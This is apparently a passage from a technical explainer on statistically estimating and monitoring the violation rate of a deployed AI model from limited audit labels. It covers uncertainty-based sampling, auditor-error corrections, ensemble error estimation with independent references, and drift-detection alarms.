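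Sampling is most efficient when each case's chance of being labelled is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on similar cases. For an opinion survey about Joe Biden, Zrnic and Candès needed over 85% fewer labels this way than with random sampling that ignored the model's predictions, but only about 25% fewer than with random sampling that used them. Most of the saving therefore came from using the predictions rather than from choosing which cases to label. Compared with random sampling that used predictions, the saving was also about 25% for a protein dataset and over 60% for census data. Choosing cases by how much models disagree might save fewer labels, since disagreement was only weakly related to error in Gleave and Irving's reward models.

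Choosing cases by a bad uncertainty score can be worse than choosing them at random. Zrnic and Candès found this with a model trained on only ten survey responses. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found the same with another poorly trained model, although the intervals still contained the true value as often as intended. They name distribution shift as one cause of bad uncertainty scores. The variance grows most when a case with a large error has a small chance of selection, and a shared error produces such cases.

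Mixing in some uniform sampling limits this damage. If half of each case's chance of being sampled comes from a uniform rate of 3.8%, no chance falls below 1.9% and no error counts for more than about 53 cases. Li and colleagues estimate the best mixture from data, and Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learn a smooth rule that turns uncertainty scores into chances. A simpler option is to divide the cases by topic. In the test by Merad and colleagues, sampling separately from five areas, such as finance and programming, worked as well as or slightly better than sampling by the judge's stated confidence.

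### When auditors make mistakes

These methods treat the auditors' labels as the truth. Suppose auditors recognise a share *s* of true violations and wrongly mark a share *a* of harmless cases. If the true violation rate is *v*, the share they mark is

$$r = s\,v + a\,(1-v), \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{r-a}{s-a}.$$

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives this correction for audits of correct answers, and the algebra is the same for violations. With a true rate of 1%, *s* = 90% and *a* = 1%, auditors mark 1.89% of cases, almost twice the true rate. The correction recovers 1% only if *a* is known precisely. Assuming *a* = 0.5% would give a corrected rate of 1.6%, and assuming 1.5% would give 0.4%. Reviewing every marked case a second time can reduce false alarms with little extra work, because few cases are marked. Missed violations also weaken the bound from a clean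 sample. If auditors recognise only 80% of violations, 300 clean cases support an upper bound of 1.25% instead of 1%.

Auditors' mistakes also distort estimates of the error that ensemble members share, because those estimates compare the members' scores with an outside reference. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the reference looks like an error shared by every member, because the same noisy score is subtracted from all of them. Ensemble B in the earlier example had no shared error, and its mean had an error variance of 0.010. If the reference had a noise variance of 0.04, the mean would appear to have an error variance of 0.050, while the disagreement among members would not change.

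Two independent references remove this effect. Let *e* be the error of the ensemble's mean and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ the errors of the references, all averaging zero. Multiplying the two measured errors and averaging over cases gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e-\eta_1)(e-\eta_2)\big] = \mathbb{E}[e^2],$$

provided that the three errors are uncorrelated. In a simulation that met this condition, the result stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625 at every noise level.

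Real references may not meet the condition. If both references shared the ensemble's reliance on keywords, the shared error would cancel out of the calculation and the ensemble would look better than it is. Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a learned judge. Their two learned references had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts. The method also suits numerical scores better than yes-or-no labels. With yes-or-no labels, an auditor can err on a true violation only by missing it, so two auditors' errors are related even if they work separately.

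For yes-or-no labels, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows that several imperfect labels can replace a perfect one if their errors are independent given the true label and certain measured features. Several annotators can make the same mistake because a text is long or difficult, but the method allows for this if length and difficulty are among the measured features.

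### Repeating the sample under drift

A labelled sample describes only the period it came from, so sampling has to continue for as long as conditions can change. The rate of labelling limits how often an operator can update the estimate. At 50 labels a week, collecting 300 takes six weeks, and finding no violations among them supports "below 1%" only for the average over those weeks. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes more labels. A random sample of 900 would contain an average of 9 violations at the lower rate and 18 at the higher one. An alarm set to go off at 15 or more violations would do so about 4% of the time at the lower rate and 79% at the higher one.

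A practical schedule is to label a few random cases every day and a larger sample after a known change, such as a new model version or a new policy. An alarm that doesn't need labels can also trigger extra labelling to check whether the violation rate has changed.

Repeated checks produce more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid this with a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment that holds at all times simultaneously. Their method raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, even if conditions keep drifting. The same method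 can track violations instead of errors.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds predictions to this method. Each step of its tests supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. As images became noisier, an image classifier's average error passed its limit at step 600. The alarm went off at about step 760 with predictions and 800 without them, while a label-free method raised no alarm during the test. For a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm went off at about step 500 with predictions and 530 without. Even with predictions, detection took about 160 to 220 labels after the error passed the limit. These settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter cap on false alarms would have meant a longer delay.

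Averaging over the whole deployment can make the estimate much slower to reflect a rise in the violation rate. Suppose the rate is 1% for 100 weeks and then jumps to 3%. Even with perfect measurement, the average would take another 100 weeks to reach 2%, while an average over the latest ten weeks would take five. Merad and colleagues recommend such a moving window, with at least 50 labels in each batch. Fifty may be too few when violations are rare, because at a rate of 2% a batch of that size contains only one violation on average.

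Labels often arrive late, for example when an expert has to investigate each case. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method accepts delayed batches. An operator should choose the sample when the actions happen and assign each label to the date of the action. Estimating from whichever labels come back first can mislead, because obvious violations may take less time to judge than subtle ones. It is safer to wait until a batch is complete, or to have reviewers finish a small random part of it quickly.

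Until new labels arrive, an operator could correct new predictions with old labels, but this assumes that the model's average error has not changed. In the example above, the old labels add 0.6 points to the share of flagged cases. If missed violations now make up 2% of actions instead of 0.8%, the correction should be 1.8 points, so the estimate is 1.2 points too low.
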